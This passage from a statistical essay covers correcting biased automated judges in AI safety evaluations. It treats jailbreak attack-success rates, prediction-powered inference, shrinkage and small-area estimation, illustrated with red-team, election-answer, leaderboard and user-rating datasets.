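| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o, scores from 1 to 5, no criteria | 67% | 1.6% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 81% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 16.9% |

Five of the six judges overestimate the attack success rate when the true rate is 2%, and five underestimate it when the true rate is 20%. The bias is zero when the true rate equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. The observed rate is too high below that point and too low above it. The same judge can therefore overestimate the success rate in categories where attacks rarely succeed and underestimate it in the category where they succeed most often.

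This also means that a judge can match the overall human rate by luck. The GPT-4o judge that scored from 1 to 5 missed 16 successes and counted 16 failures as successes, so its rate of 4.6% equaled the human rate. At a true rate of 20%, the same error rates would make the judge's rate 5.4 points too low.

The sensitivities in the table are rough, since they rest on 48 successes and one person's labels. They would also change with the model under test. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other. The expected observed rates are 46% and 60%, so the systems appear to differ even though their true rates are the same.

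*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that, on responses to unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for one model and 58% accurate for another, in samples where random guessing would score 50%. These figures understate judges' accuracy on ordinary data, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge.

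The proxy's bias depends on the attack as well as the judge, because each extra attempt is another chance for a false positive. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of failed attempts as successes and its errors are independent, 50 harmless responses to a request will produce at least one false success 64% of the time. When Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 responses to each of 50 unaltered requests, the refusal-phrase judge counted all 50 requests as successes. The language-model judge with detailed instructions counted half of them, and an informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples many responses had the highest success rate before a correction for false positives and the lowest after it.

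### Attempts that nobody could score

Other errors lower the rate. A request may fail to reach the model, a provider's filter may block the response, or the response may arrive incomplete. Testing software often records such attempts as failed attacks. Let u₁ be the share of real successes that cannot be scored and u₀ the same share for failures. From the error rates that Noumi and colleagues derive for this case, the expected result is

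observed rate = sensitivity × (1 − u₁) × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − u₀) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the judge is perfect and the true rate is 10%, but 40% of successes and 5% of failures are unscoreable. The observed rate is then 6%. Noumi and colleagues expect u₁ to exceed u₀ in practice because filters tend to block the responses in which an attack is working. They don't measure either share, but their argument is plausible. If it is right, the test would miss some of the most harmful responses.

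Excluding the unscoreable attempts only partly solves the problem. In this example, it raises the observed rate only to 6.6%, because the remaining attempts still contain too few successes. It is safer to report a range for the true rate, from 6% if every unscoreable attempt failed to 14.5% if every one succeeded.

Bounite and Iklassov found that this error can be large. In four of their runs, a formatting problem caused the software to reject all 400 requests before they reached the model, and the benchmark reported a success rate of 0%. In another case, the software rejected 64 to 71 of the 400 requests when a defence was in use. The benchmark reported success rates of 30.0% with the defence and 30.5% without it, so the defence seemed to make almost no difference. Among the 320 requests that reached the model in every run, the attack succeeded more often with the defence (35.6%) than without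 it (30.3%).

### Borrowing from a rate with several biases

An evaluator can remove some of this bias before using any statistical method by allowing the same number of attempts in the automated test as in the human trial, applying the same definition of success, and reporting unscoreable attempts separately.

The judge's errors are harder to remove because its error rates vary by category. If its sensitivity and false-positive rate were the same in every category, the observed rate would rise linearly with the true rate, and a regression like Fay and Herriot's could estimate that line from the human results and correct for it, given enough categories. But OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 successes it missed were answers to requests for misinformation. Most of its false alarms for Llama-3 came from requests about bombs and other weapons. Its rate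 would probably be too low for misinformation and too high for weapons, and subtracting the average gap would not remove this bias.

Replacing the judge changes the bias again. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that rescoring one model's stored responses with a stricter judge lowered one attack's success rate from 79% to 68%, but another's only from 67% to 65%. No single adjustment would convert the old rates into the new ones. An evaluator who has kept the responses from earlier tests can rescore them with the new judge, so past pairs of human and automated results remain usable.

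Rescoring doesn't help when the model or the attacker changes, because the stored responses came from the old model or attacker. A judge that worked well on an earlier model may miss a new model's successes or misclassify its refusals. The evaluator can't detect this from the automated rate alone and needs people to label some of the new responses.

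## An audit of election answers: correcting the proxy on items that people also label

When people label some of the responses that an automated judge has also scored, an evaluator can estimate the judge's bias directly from the paired scores and subtract it. The result is unbiased however poor the judge is. Shrinkage methods start from two averages, one human and one automated, and have to infer the bias from the gap between them. With paired scores, the gain in precision depends on whether the judge and the people agree about which items succeeded.

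### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gave this approach its name, usually shortened to PPI. Suppose a judge scores N items and people label n of them, chosen at random. The estimate is

average proxy score on all N items + average of (human label − proxy score) on the n labelled items

For example, a judge counts 20% of 10,000 responses as successful attacks. Among 100 labelled responses, the judge counts 22 successes and people count 15. The judge's rate is 7 points too high on the labelled responses, so the PPI estimate is 20 − 7 = 13%.

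The human labels alone would give 15%. The estimate is lower because the labelled sample seems to contain more than its share of successes: the judge's rate was 22% there and 20% overall. PPI can be written as the human average plus an adjustment for this bad luck, 15 + (20 − 22). The power-tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a number λ:

human average + λ × (proxy average on all items − proxy average on labelled items)

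At λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. For any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased, because a random sample has the same expected proxy average as the whole. The best λ is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the proxy score, which is the slope of a regression of human labels on proxy scores. If ρ is the correlation between the two scores and N is very large, the variance is then

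variance of the human average × (1 − ρ²)

The next table works this out for three correlations. Its last column assumes that proxy scores and human labels have the same variance.

| Correlation | Variance with the best λ, against human labels alone | Interval length | Human labels needed to match 100 paired ones | Variance of ordinary PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 5% shorter | 110 | 1.40 |
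| 0.6 | 0.64 | 20% shorter | 156 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 56% shorter | 526 | 0.20 |

The saving is small unless the correlation is high. A correlation of 0.6 saves only about a third of the labels. The saving also shrinks as people label a larger share of the items, because the variance falls by a fraction ρ²(1 − n/N). Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, simulated 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items with a correlation of 0.9. The resulting estimate was as precise as one from about 1,100 human labels alone, as the formula predicts. With an unlimited supply of unlabelled items, it would have been as precise as one from over 2,600.

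The size of the proxy bias does not appear in these formulas. A judge that scores every item exactly 30 points too high is perfect for PPI, but it would be almost useless as a shrinkage target because its average is wrong. Shrinkage works ideally with any judge whose average is right, even one that cannot tell successes from failures and is therefore useless for PPI.

### The cost of having few labels

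In practice the evaluator must estimate λ from the same few labels, and errors in λ add variance. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate exactly how much in *No Free Lunch*. For normally distributed scores and unlimited unlabelled items, the tuned estimate has lower variance than the human average only if the correlation between judge and human scores exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.16 for 40. With 20 labels, using an uninformative judge adds only about 5% to the variance.

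On a real protein dataset where predictions correlated at 0.81 with the true labels, tuned PPI lowered the error only when there were about 10 or more labels. It needed about 20 when Mani and colleagues kept the estimate unbiased by estimating λ on one half of the labels and applying it to the other.

Intervals are a bigger concern because the usual variance formula treats the estimated λ as if it were known in advance. The formula therefore always gives a shorter interval than the human labels alone, even when the true variance is larger. With 20 labels from the protein data, the intervals covered the truth only 87% of the time. Martinon and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, when there are fewer than about 50 labels.

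### The election audit

Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, used PPI to audit whether language models answer election questions differently for different users. An earlier project had asked 12 models the same questions over the four months before the 2024 US presidential election, sometimes adding an opening such as "I am a Democrat." Emmenegger and colleagues took one day's answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 186 questions about the candidates and the election process.

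They compared every pair of the seven openings about race (six identities and no opening) and every pair of the three about party, giving 24 comparisons for each model and 72 in all. For each comparison, they wanted to estimate the average similarity between the two answers in a pair, across 186 pairs.

The earlier project had measured similarity with embeddings, numerical representations of text. Embeddings also reflect wording and style, so a low similarity might not mean that users learned anything different. Emmenegger and colleagues instead asked people to judge how similar the answers were in "deep meaning", which covers facts, tone and framing. Raters chose one of four options from very dissimilar (scored 0) to very similar (scored 1), and the label was the average of five ratings.

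Labelling 40 answer pairs in each comparison took 14,400 ratings from 5,760 people. Labelling all 186 pairs would have taken almost 67,000 ratings. GPT-5-mini served as the proxy and scored every pair.

Forty labels are few for one comparison, but the other 71 comparisons have 2,840 more. Emmenegger and colleagues use them to recalibrate the proxy:

1. They set one comparison aside and pool the labelled pairs from the others.
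2. They fit a curve that predicts the human label from the proxy score. The curve can bend but never falls as the score rises.
3. They pass the proxy scores of the comparison they set aside through this curve.
4. They apply PPI to the recalibrated scores, using that comparison's own 40 labels for the correction.

The last step keeps each comparison's estimate unbiased, even if the judge behaves unusually in that comparison and the shared curve, fitted across comparisons, fits it badly. A bad fit makes the interval longer. Fay and Herriot's method has no such step. A second version of the method blends the shared curve with one fitted to the comparison's own labels. This version performs better when comparisons differ but needs more labels to work well.

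Nobody had labelled all the pairs, so Emmenegger and colleagues first tested the methods with GPT-5-mini's scores as the truth and GPT-4o-mini's as the proxy. Over 100 random choices of labelled pairs, the shared curve gave the lowest errors and the shortest intervals. When labels were few, every method's intervals missed the truth too often, mainly because of the tuning of λ. Fixing λ at 1 improved coverage and barely changed the shared-curve method's errors.

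They therefore left out the tuning when they used the human labels. The shared curve again gave the shortest intervals, and with more labels the blended version matched it. The paper shows these widths only in a graph and gives no percentage for the reduction. It also cannot show whether the intervals were accurate, because the true averages are unknown.

Ordinary PPI has no tuning step, so it uses GPT-5-mini's scores on their original scale. Some of the improvement on the human data may therefore come from putting the scores on a better scale, which tuning would also have done.

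### Why a straight-line correction adds nothing

Suppose the other comparisons show that the judge's scores are 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from every proxy score doesn't change the PPI estimate, because PPI uses the difference between two proxy averages and the 10 points cancel. Doubling every score doesn't change the estimate either once λ is tuned, because the best λ halves.

Emmenegger and colleagues turn this into a theorem. The best variance of tuned PPI depends on the proxy only through its squared correlation with the human labels, and a straight-line transformation leaves that correlation as it was. However many comparisons an evaluator has, shifting and rescaling the scores cannot beat tuned PPI in large samples. A gain is possible only if the average human label, plotted against the proxy score, forms a curve. The largest possible reduction in variance is

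variance of the human average × (R² − ρ²)

R² is the share of the variation in human labels that the best curve explains, and ρ² is the share that the best straight line explains.

For example, suppose a judge gives scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 equally often, and people count 10% of the items at each of the two lower scores as successes and 90% of the items at the top score. The best-fitting line explains 46% of the variation in the human labels, and the best-fitting curve explains 61%. Tuned PPI then has 54% of the variance of the human average, and recalibration lowers this to 39%.

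Recalibration cannot help if the judge answers only yes or no, because a straight line passes through any two points. To borrow from other categories this way, an evaluator needs a judge that gives graded scores.

The theorem applies to large samples. With 20 labels, a slope learned from thousands of labels elsewhere may work better than a noisy λ estimated from those 20, which would explain why tuning made so little difference in the audit.

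### Shrinking after the correction

PPI can waste a good proxy. Even if the judge's average is exactly right in every category, PPI keeps whatever variance the judge cannot predict item by item. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, therefore correct each category with tuned PPI and then shrink the result toward the proxy's average:

final estimate = PPI estimate + w × (proxy average − PPI estimate)

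w = u / (u + ω)

Here u is the variance of the category's PPI estimate, and ω corresponds to the typical squared proxy bias. The borrowing weight has the same form as Fay and Herriot's, but u is smaller than the variance of the human labels alone, so the method borrows less.

Li and Ignatiadis choose the single value of ω that minimises an unbiased estimate of the total squared error. Their error estimate is similar to Stein's, with an extra term because the same proxy scores enter both the estimate being shrunk and its target. It uses only means, variances and covariances, so the errors do not have to be normal.

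They prove that as the number of categories grows, the average MSE is no higher than that of tuned PPI or the proxy alone, whichever is lower. The result assumes that the variances and correlations within each category are known, and it does not apply to individual categories.

In their main test, Li and Ignatiadis treated each of 200 food products on Amazon as a category and estimated its average star rating. They hid 80% of the ratings and used a language model to predict ratings from the review text, once without further training and once after training it on reviews of other products. In another test, they estimated the share of spiral galaxies in each of 122 groups. The table gives each method's MSE as a percentage of the MSE from using the human labels alone.

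| Method | Amazon, untrained proxy | Amazon, trained proxy | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 170% | 16% | 347% |
| Human labels shrunk toward the proxy | 66% | 16% | 73% |
| Tuned PPI | 44% | 26% | 49% |
| Tuned PPI, then shrinkage | 35% | 14% | 43% |

The untrained proxy gave a worse estimate than the human labels, but using it in PPI cut the error by more than half. With the trained proxy, shrinkage did better than PPI. The combination had the lowest error in all three tests, and an evaluator could have used it without knowing beforehand which kind of proxy was available.

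Even under these favourable conditions, with over a hundred categories and roughly 40 to 180 labels for each product, the combined estimate was further from the truth than the human labels alone in 19% to 33% of categories.

### Putting some of the bias back

Li and Ignatiadis provide no intervals. In *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of data but aim for short intervals instead of a low total error. PPI subtracts the proxy's whole estimated bias, although some of that estimate is noise. Ling and colleagues use all the categories to estimate how large the biases usually are, then subtract only the part that is likely to be real.

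In the simplest version, the biases come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance A, and the estimate of a category's bias has variance t. If the proxy average has negligible noise, the method subtracts A/(A + t) of the estimated bias and uses At/(A + t) as the variance for the interval.

Suppose the proxy gives 20%, and the labelled items suggest that this is 8 points too high, with a standard error of 6 points. If biases are typically about 6 points, the method subtracts half of the 8 points. This gives an estimate of 16%, compared with 12% from PPI, and an interval 29% shorter than PPI's.

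This approach assumes that the categories' biases come from a common distribution but assumes nothing about the true rates. Ling and colleagues prove that, with many categories, the intervals reach their stated coverage on average over the categories and their possible biases. They also offer a version that estimates the shape of the bias distribution instead of assuming it is normal.

They tried both versions on 298 pairs of language models from LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They estimated how often people preferred one model to the other, using a proxy from a model trained to predict human preferences. Intervals based on the proxy alone should have missed 10% of the true rates but missed 65%. The normal version's intervals missed 11% and were 25% shorter than those from human votes alone and 23% shorter than those from tuned PPI. The flexible version's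 intervals were 29% shorter than those from human votes alone but missed 15%.

On the Amazon ratings, the flexible version's intervals were 48% shorter than those from human labels and 17% shorter than those from tuned PPI. They missed only 3.7% of the true averages.

The theory helps to explain the poor result on LM Arena. The flexible version learns slowly when nearly all the noise in the bias estimate comes from the human labels. This will usually be the case in AI evaluation, where a proxy based on thousands of runs has almost no noise of its own, so the normal version is probably the better choice there.

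### One bad category among twenty

A proxy can be accurate on average and still fail seriously in one category. Suppose PPI estimates in 20 categories each have a standard error of 10 points. The proxy is 5 points too high or too low in 19 of them and 30 points too low in the other one. The average squared bias is (19 × 25 + 900)/20, or about 69.

With that value for A, rebiasing cuts total squared error by 59% and interval length by 36%. Averaged over the 20 categories, the intervals cover the truth about 95% of the time, as expected. But coverage is 99% in the 19 ordinary categories and about 10% in the last, where the estimate is typically 18 points too low. The PPI interval for that category would cover the truth 95% of the time.

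A decision about one harm type therefore still needs an interval based on that category's own labels, even though rebiasing gives the lower total error. Emmenegger and colleagues' method can provide one because it uses data from other categories only to improve the proxy, then corrects each category separately. The gain is limited to how much a curve can improve the proxy.

### Pairing red-team transcripts

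A person and an automated evaluator can easily grade the same red-team transcript. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the two on 600 attempts to elicit harmful answers. The evaluator agreed with people on 89.0% of the attempts but missed 23.6% of those that people counted as successes. This miss rate was 33% in biology and 11.4% in cyber.

High agreement does not guarantee a high correlation when successes are rare. The judge from the earlier example has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If 20% of attacks truly succeed, its correlation with the human labels is 0.82, and tuned PPI cuts the variance by 67%. If 2% succeed, most of the judge's positives are false, so the correlation drops to 0.48 and tuned PPI cuts the variance by only 23%. Ordinary PPI would then have two and a half times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone.

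With few labels, tuning can also fail completely. If a random sample of 20 attempts contains no successes, the estimated λ is zero, and so is the estimated rate, regardless of the judge's results on the other attempts.

A better plan is to use the judge to choose which attempts people label. Suppose the true rate is 2% and the judge flags 670 of 10,000 attempts. People label 100 flagged attempts and 100 others, and the evaluator weights each group's rate by its share of the 10,000 attempts. The variance of the estimate is 72% lower than from labeling 200 attempts chosen at random.

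Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from attempts that the judge did not flag. People will usually find no successes among the 100 they check, but the success rate in that group could still be as high as 3%, so the evaluator can't rule out an overall rate of nearly 5%.

The weighting is essential because *AI Security Leaderboard* balanced 400 of its 600 attempts between those the evaluator had counted as successes and those it had not. If the evaluator counted fewer than half of all attempts as successes, an unweighted miss rate from such a sample is too low.

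*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that PPI needs labelled responses from each model being tested. An evaluator could instead correct every model's observed rate using the same estimates of the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model, which is often untrue.

Even with perfect labels, PPI removes only the bias from grading, not the bias from other differences between the automated attacks and the human trial. An evaluator could correct the grading with PPI and then shrink the human trial's estimate toward the corrected rate, but the size of the remaining bias would still be unknown.

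### Partial pairing in uplift trials

In an uplift trial, there is usually no automated benchmark run that corresponds to a particular participant. If the human and automated results are independent, their covariance is zero, so the best λ is zero and tuned PPI returns the human estimate unchanged.

Rebiasing is still possible, because Ling and colleagues also allow the unbiased estimate to come from separate data. The gap between the automated and human results is then the bias estimate. But Ling and colleagues could learn the usual size of the biases from hundreds of categories in their tests, while the 2025 wet-lab trial had five tasks.

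Another option is to use AI predictions of each participant's result, as Lowe and colleagues do. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, recommend including such predictions in an ordinary regression, which reduces the variance in each group by a fraction ρ². They describe this as harmless when the predictions are useless, which is true of large trials. With a few dozen participants, however, the regression estimates its coefficient from little data and incurs the small penalty that Mani and colleagues found.

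The gains depend heavily on the outcome being measured. In one of Lowe and colleagues' case studies, using predictions improved precision as much as adding almost 50% more participants would have. Arbour and colleagues cite a comparison of 50 biomedical trials in which adjusting for participants' characteristics typically cut the variance by 13% for continuous outcomes and 5% for yes-or-no outcomes.

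Prediction helps even less when success is rare. Suppose a perfect forecaster knew which fifth of the participants had a 20% chance of success each, and that the rest had a 2.5% chance, for an overall rate of 6%. Those forecasts would cut the variance by only 9%.

A trial could also use a proxy measured partway through the work. Many participants would complete a cheap early stage, such as writing a plan, and a judge would score every plan. A random subset would continue to the laboratory, and PPI would use the other participants' scores to improve the estimated success rate. The evaluator would have to do this separately for the groups with and without AI, because AI help changes the plans too.

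The cloning task in the wet-lab trial gives an idea of the benefit. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 29 had a workable plan and 12 succeeded. If all 12 were among the 29, the correlation between having a workable plan and succeeding was about 0.52. With 150 planners and 50 laboratory places, a judge that recognised workable plans perfectly would cut the variance of the estimated success rate by 18%. The 50 places would then give about the same precision as 61 without the judge, but this would require recruiting 100 more people to write plans.

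## Leaderboard scores and user ratings: small-area estimation tested on AI systems

The election audit could not show whether its estimates were accurate, because nobody had labelled every pair of answers. With fully labelled data, a researcher can hide most of the labels, estimate each category's average from the remaining ones, and compare the estimates with the true averages. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) does this with two large sets of AI results.

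### Earlier work on benchmark topics

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, had already applied empirical Bayes shrinkage to AI benchmarks to estimate a language model's accuracy on each topic in a question set from only a few questions per topic. They shrank each topic's share of correct answers toward a regression prediction based on the text of the questions, the model's confidence scores and the model's identity.

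The tests covered four models on multiple-choice datasets, most with dozens to hundreds of topics. On average, the shrinkage estimates had an MSE 30% lower than the direct estimates and 20% lower than the regression alone. With exactly 20 questions per topic, the typical reduction against the direct estimates was 16%. But shrinkage raised the MSE by 60% on one set of text-generation tasks, where the direct estimates were already precise and the regression was poor.

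The regression's predictions differed between models but varied little across topics for any one model, so the method came close to shrinking every topic's estimate toward the model's overall accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues left open how to choose the regression.

### Two datasets with every answer known

The first dataset that Kawano, Li and Parker used comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of how thousands of models answered the same questions. It has 9,324 questions in 34 task types from five benchmarks. They aimed to estimate the accuracy of one model, Microsoft's phi-4, on each task type after seeing its graded answers to 10% of the questions. That gave 932 labels, or about 27 per task type.

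Kawano and colleagues tried three proxies. Two were the answers of older models, one a mathematics specialist and the other a small generalist. The third was each question's historical difficulty, the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had answered it correctly. Across questions, phi-4's answers correlated at 0.31 and 0.33 with those of the two models and at 0.61 with historical difficulty.

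The second dataset, PRISM, contains 68,371 ratings that 1,500 people gave to chatbot responses, on a scale from 1 to 100. The ratings fall into 63 categories, one for each combination of 21 models and three types of conversation. A 10% sample gave about 108 ratings per category. As a proxy, GPT-5-nano read every conversation and predicted the user's rating, which cost about six dollars in total.

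The researchers drew 100 random samples from each dataset. Because they knew every true average, they could calculate the error of each method exactly.

### Prediction-powered smoothing

Their method, prediction-powered smoothing, combines tuned PPI with the Fay-Herriot model:

1. The analyst averages the labels in each category.
2. The analyst corrects each average with tuned PPI, fitting a single λ to the labels from all the categories together.
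3. The analyst fits a regression across categories that predicts each category's true average from its proxy average.
4. The analyst moves each corrected average part of the way to its prediction. The borrowing weight is d/(d + A), where d is the variance of the corrected average and A is the variance of the regression's misfit.

The method therefore uses the proxy twice. In step 2, the proxy corrects for which items happened to be labelled, which lowers d. In step 3, it sets the target toward which each category's estimate moves, and a better target makes A smaller.

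Suppose the labelled items in a category average 60%, and the proxy averages 54% on those items but 50% on all items. With λ = 0.5, the corrected average is 60 − 0.5 × (54 − 50) = 58%. Suppose also that this corrected average has a standard error of 8 points, the regression predicts 52%, and the regression's typical misfit is 6 points. The borrowing weight is then 8²/(8² + 6²) = 0.64, and the final estimate is 58 − 0.64 × (58 − 52), or about 54%.

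Li and Ignatiadis also use the proxy twice, but they shrink toward the proxy average, so a bias that all the categories share stays in their targets. In their simulation with 200 categories, 20 labels in each and a flawed proxy, shrinking the uncorrected averages toward the proxy raised the MSE by 21%, while applying the item-level correction before shrinking lowered it by 21%.

A second version of Kawano and colleagues' method uses the task hierarchy by adding an effect for each of the five benchmarks to the prediction. The estimate for a task type therefore draws most on data from other task types in the same benchmark.

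### Results on the leaderboard

The table gives each method's root mean squared error over the 34 task types, in percentage points.

| Method | Mathematics specialist as proxy | Small generalist as proxy | Historical difficulty as proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Labels shrunk toward a common average, no proxy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| PPI without tuning | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
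| Tuned PPI | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Labels shrunk toward the proxy's prediction | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing with task hierarchy | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

With historical difficulty as the proxy, smoothing cut the error from 8.2 points to 6.1, and the task hierarchy cut it to 5.9. These are reductions of 45% and 47% in MSE. The hierarchical estimate from 932 labels was nearly as accurate as an estimate from twice as many labels alone, which had an error of 5.6 points. The benefit shrinks as labels accumulate, and the hierarchy's reduction in MSE fell to 33% when the researchers labelled 30% of the questions.

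With the weak proxies, PPI without tuning had an MSE about 65% higher than that of the labels alone. Tuning reduced λ to about a third, which made PPI barely better than the labels alone. Smoothing still lowered the MSE by 15% with the specialist and 24% with the generalist.

Pooling the categories without a proxy lowered the MSE by only 4%, so most of the benefit of shrinkage in this study came from having a separate target for each category. A common average was a good target for Efron and Morris's batters because they had similar abilities, but phi-4's accuracy probably varies too much between task types for one to work well here. The researchers had to drop one task type because phi-4 answered every question in it correctly.

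The two weak proxies had almost the same correlation with phi-4's answers, but the generalist was a much better shrinkage target. Adding the proxy's category averages to the regression lowered the MSE by a further 20% for the generalist and 7% for the specialist. The specialist did well on mathematics and poorly on following instructions, so its averages were a poor guide to phi-4's strengths. Correcting individual items with the generalist's answers lowered the MSE by less than 1%. Much of the generalist's correlation with phi-4 probably arose because both did poorly on the same types of task, which makes its category averages a good target but means its individual answers help little within a category.

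An evaluator therefore can't rank automated judges by how often they agree with people on single items. Two judges with the same mediocre agreement rate on individual transcripts may differ in whether they rank the harm types correctly. The task hierarchy can correct some of the judges' errors. It helped the specialist most, because its errors were similar within each benchmark.

Averaged over the categories, the 95% intervals covered between 93% and 95% of the true accuracies for every method.

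### Letting the amount of borrowing vary

Kawano and colleagues fit one regression for all categories, so they assume that a given rise in the proxy means the same thing in each category. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) relaxes this assumption in a method for school assessments, where some groups of students are too small for officials to publish their results.

The standard model they compare it with lets each state or country have its own overall level but assumes that every other effect, such as that of family background, is the same everywhere. Their method gives each area its own value for every effect and estimates how much each effect varies between areas. The less an effect varies, the more each area's estimate of it draws on data from the other areas.

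In data from 78 countries, the effect of socioeconomic status on mathematics scores varied little between countries, with a standard deviation of 9 points. The effects of being an immigrant or a child of immigrants varied more, with standard deviations of 39 and 29 points. Similarly, in tests of AI models, human red-teamers' success might rise with an automated judge's score at the same rate in every harm type, even if their success rate at any given score differed greatly between types. An evaluator should then borrow heavily from other harm types when estimating the slope, but only lightly when estimating the level.

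In a simulation where Yavuz and Kaplan knew the true averages, letting the borrowing vary improved interval coverage but made the estimates less accurate. Their 95% intervals covered 93% of the true averages, while the standard model's covered 72% when the states were similar and 50% when they were not. Their root mean squared error was 13.6 points against the standard model's 6.3 for similar states, and 13.5 against 8.4 for dissimilar ones.

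Much of the extra error came from groups with three students or fewer. Among groups of more than 30 students in dissimilar states, the new method was slightly more accurate, with an error of 6.4 points compared with 7.1.

The gain in coverage does not depend on Yavuz and Kaplan's choice of prior. A conventional model performed almost identically when they let its effects differ by country. With 78 countries, the data are sufficient to estimate how much each effect varies. They note that the prior matters more when there are fewer areas. This would apply to an evaluator with six harm types.

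### Choosing an estimator from one sample

The best method also depends on the data. In the user-rating study, the task hierarchy helped when GPT-5-nano's predictions were the only proxy. When Kawano and colleagues added facts about each response, such as its length and whether the user had chosen it over the alternatives, the version without the hierarchy was the more accurate one. Its error was 1.5 rating points, compared with 2.5 for the labels alone, which is a 63% reduction in MSE. This figure overstates the gain from automated proxies, because the user's choice is a human judgement, and users rated the responses they chose 28 points higher on average.

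An evaluator with only one sample has to estimate these errors, commonly by cross-validation. The evaluator randomly splits the labels in each category into, say, five parts, calculates an estimate from four, and compares it with the average label in the fifth. After doing this for each part in turn, the evaluator averages the squared differences.

This simple score is too high because the average of the held-out fifth is noisy. Dong and Li (2026), in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, remove the noise caused by the random split by subtracting the variance of the five held-out averages and adding twice their covariance with the corresponding estimates.

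Another bias remains because all five parts come from the same sample. If that sample has unusually high ratings, so do its parts, and an estimator that stays close to the labels looks better than it is. Dong and Li calculate an upper limit on this bias and call a comparison inconclusive if the difference in scores is below the limit. In the user-rating study, the limit was so high that every comparison was inconclusive.

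Kawano and colleagues estimate the bias instead. They add 2c − v to the score, where v is the variance of the label average and c is its covariance with the estimator under test. This raises the score by v for the labels alone, since c then equals v, and lowers it by v for an estimator that ignores the labels, since c is then zero.

If an estimator moves the label average a fixed fraction w of the way to a fixed target, c is (1 − w)v. With many parts, the corrected score then approaches the unbiased estimate of error that Rosenman and colleagues minimised to choose their borrowing weight. Cross-validation extends the idea to more complicated estimators, as long as the analyst can work out c.

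The next table compares this score with three alternatives that use the same number of labels. In the last two rows, the analyst fits the estimators on one sample and tests them on a separate one. The best of the seven candidate estimators had an error of 1.53.

| Way of choosing | Error of the chosen estimator | Reported error divided by true error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected cross-validation | 1.54 | 1.07 |
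| Simple cross-validation | 1.53 | 4.00 |
| Two samples, half the labels in each | 1.56 | 2.59 |
| Two samples, 80% for fitting and 20% for testing | 1.68 | 3.54 |

The correction did not improve the choice of estimator, since simple cross-validation worked equally well. It does let the evaluator report a realistic error, though that error is right only on average. In the one sample that Kawano and colleagues work through in detail, the score for the chosen estimator was 1.09, about 30% too low.

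Another popular check is to leave out a whole category and predict it from the others. Dong and Li show that this can favour the wrong method. In 50 simulated surveys of female literacy in Zambia's ten provinces, the check always ranked a model that shrank far too much above a better one, while their own score always ranked the better model first. Leaving out a province tests how well a model predicts a place with no data, and removing local data hurts flexible models more than rigid ones. The check suits an evaluator who has only automated results for a new AI model, but not one who is deciding how far to shrink the estimate from a new human trial.

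Dong and Li could not tell which of two reasonable models was better overall on the real Zambian survey. But when they checked each province separately, they found that one model had shrunk the estimates for Lusaka and Copperbelt, the two provinces with the highest literacy, too far. Given enough labels, an evaluator could run the same check on the harm type with the highest success rate.

### Labels from a random selection

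All these results depend on choosing the labelled items at random. Items can have different chances of being selected, but the analyst must know those chances, and none can be zero. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026), which also uses proxies to reduce variance, likewise assumes random selection.

Kawano and colleagues repeated the user-rating study but made responses that the user had rejected about twice as likely to enter the sample, then analysed the data as if the selection had been random. The correlation between a response's rating and its chance of selection was only about 0.03 in magnitude, which produces a bias similar to that of a typical opt-in online survey.

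The resulting bias did not shrink as the sample grew, and the intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have. Users rated chosen responses 81.7 on average and the others 54.1. If half of all responses were chosen, the sample average would be about 4 points too low. With a standard error of 2.5 points, as in the 10% sample, a 95% interval would contain the true value about 64% of the time. With twice as many labels, coverage would fall to about a third.

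PPI cannot correct this, because it estimates the proxy's error from the same unrepresentative labels. GPT-5-nano did not detect the difference either. Its predictions for chosen and rejected responses differed by only about 5 points.

Safety teams could easily make this mistake by having people label only the transcripts that a filter flags or a user complains about. They would then learn little about the rest. A weighted sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts, as in the earlier example, avoids the problem.

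### From benchmarks to dangerous-capability trials

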